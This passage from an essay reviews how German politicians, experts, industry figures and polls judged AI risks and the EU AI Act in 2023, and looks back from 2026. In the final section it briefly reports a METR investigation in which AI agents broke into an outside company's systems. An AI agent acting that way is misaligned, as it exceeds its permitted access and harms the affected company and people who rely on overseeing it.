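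He also criticised "digital experts" who earn money advising businesses and then shape public opinion in newspapers and talk shows. One of his targets was Lobo, who had told ZDF in April 2023 that "we must now embrace AI with full force". Simanowski cites ZDF's website for the remark but names no programme, so it is unclear whether Lobo said it on television.

Alena Buyx, who chaired the Ethics Council at the time, took the warnings from AI developers more seriously than Simon did. In the television appearances that TUM summarised, she called the warnings a wake-up call and said the technology was developing rapidly and to some extent on its own. She also reminded viewers that laws already applied to AI and that new ones were coming.

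Buyx wanted everyone involved to agree on red lines, including that AI should not replace human beings. She also called for foresight about changes to the labour market, and for limits on dangerous applications and increasingly powerful disinformation. Politicians and the public, she said, would have to demand this from the big companies. Hardly anyone would object to her call for society to shape AI, partly because it leaves the difficult choices open. A ban on replacing people, for example, could apply to judges, call centre workers or both.

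### What parliament heard

On behalf of the Bundestag's technology assessment office, Albrecht (2023) explained the technology to the German parliament in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, published on 21 April. By then, politicians in several state parliaments had delivered speeches written by ChatGPT.

Like Hinrich Schütze, Albrecht warned of fluent but false answers. Because people tend to accept a machine's results uncritically, he thought ChatGPT could be used responsibly only where users could judge the answer or where accuracy mattered less. He expected more spam, better phishing attacks and targeted disinformation, and noted that countermeasures, including software to detect AI-written text, did not yet work well enough. He thought ChatGPT might also increase inequality, since not everyone has the skills to use it well or could pay for it if prices rose.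 He also saw development concentrating in a few rich companies while public research lost importance.

The paper's summary does not list loss of control among the risks. This was reasonable because members of parliament had asked specifically about ChatGPT. But an assessment of one product becomes outdated quickly, and Albrecht himself stressed that the speed of development made the work of political institutions hard. He favoured international regulation such as the AI Act, provided it did not hinder innovation.

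Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, which he described as Europe's only provider of comparable large models, told the Bundestag's digital committee that the draft Act was already doing so. He submitted his statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, for a hearing on 24 May. The draft contained many vague legal terms. Standards bodies and regulators would have to fill the gaps, and it might take years before the European Court of Justice settled what the law meant. Until then, any company that built AI into a product risked breaking rules whose meaning was still unclear. Customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations.

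One draft article would have required developers to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Andrulis asked how a small company could do this. Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros, which he estimated was roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's funding. He was not surprised that rich foreign companies called for strong regulation, since they could afford large legal teams.

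Andrulis stood to gain from lighter rules, but he had a point about the burden on small companies. His argument is weaker as a case against safety duties in general, because a hospital that uses a language model faces the same risk of error whether a large or a small company built it. He accepted part of this, writing that businesses could hardly use AI responsibly if they could not trace how it reached its results.

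Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), proposed a compromise in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) that would have applied strict rules only to the strongest models. This would have spared most small developers and focused on the systems that worried von Wendt, but less powerful models can still discriminate or spread false information. By late November, when he proposed this, the dispute over such models had interrupted the negotiations.

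Heil said the December agreement would require developers of general models with large systemic risks to test them, reduce those risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents. Germany had wanted to exempt these models, von Wendt said, and he was glad that it had failed. But he doubted that the rules would be enough, because nobody understood how such models reached their decisions.

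Others in German politics and business were less specific. In April, Volker Wissing, the minister for digital affairs and transport, called for European regulation (Tagesspiegel, 2023). The same month, Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said the debate about bans was going in completely the wrong direction (Bitkom, 2023).

### What the polls found

German opinion looked very different in two polls from early 2023. In February, Bitkom published a survey of 1,007 people aged 16 and over, in which 73% saw AI wholly or mainly as an opportunity and 24% wholly or mainly as a danger. KIRA surveyed 2,500 adults in April. According to bidt's *Little Trust in the State when it Comes to AI Regulation*, 37.5% were somewhat or definitely against developing new AI technologies, 29.3% were in favour and 29.9% were neutral.

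GPT-4 and the pause letter came out between the two surveys, so opinion may have shifted, but the questions also differed. Someone can see AI as an opportunity and still oppose its further development. The industry association found a hopeful public and the risk centre found a worried one, and each result suited the organisation that got it.

When KIRA asked which possible effects were most worrying, 58.4% named a super AI that could threaten humanity, 56.7% influence on public discourse and 54.0% widespread surveillance. The summary from bidt, a Bavarian research institute, does not give the question's exact wording. If respondents chose from a list, it may have made some of them think of a super AI, so the figure would not measure how many thought of one unprompted.

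The three percentages add up to far more than 100, so many people named more than one danger. Fear of a super AI evidently did not stop them from worrying about surveillance or manipulation. This is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the critics were mainly concerned with the attention of politicians and the media, which the poll did not measure. Only 6.3% had some or great trust in the state to regulate AI properly, and 72.4% had little or none.

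### How these judgements look in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how AI agents broke into an outside company's systems.

This fits von Wendt's view that an AI could become dangerous without matching people at everything. He was also right to treat AI's inability to plan as temporary. The incident does not confirm his larger claim that people could not stop such a system and that it would probably destroy their future. Heesen's remark that autonomous systems can get out of control has also held up well, and her demand for product safety now looks more urgent. Budrich and Esser's view that the danger lies in people's misuse of AI is too narrow for a case like this, even if people remain responsible for the agents they build and run.

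Andrulis predicted in May 2023 that generative AI would soon operate ordinary software and carry out complex work processes. He saw this as both an economic opportunity and a threat to Germany's skilled office work, but the same ability also lets an AI agent attack a computer network. Kersting's forecast about AGI covers his whole lifetime, so three years are too few to settle it.

Von Wendt's complaint that Germans hardly took existential risk seriously is out of date. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes how, within three years of ChatGPT's release, the discussion about AI moved from the academic fringe to the centre of political debate.

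The AI Act has gone less well than its supporters hoped. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as credit scoring, where Simon saw the greatest danger. People who wanted politicians to deal with present harms first will therefore wait at least four years from the December 2023 agreement for some of the main protections. The delay is more likely due to complaints about cost and unclear rules, like those Andrulis made, than to distraction by talk of extinction.
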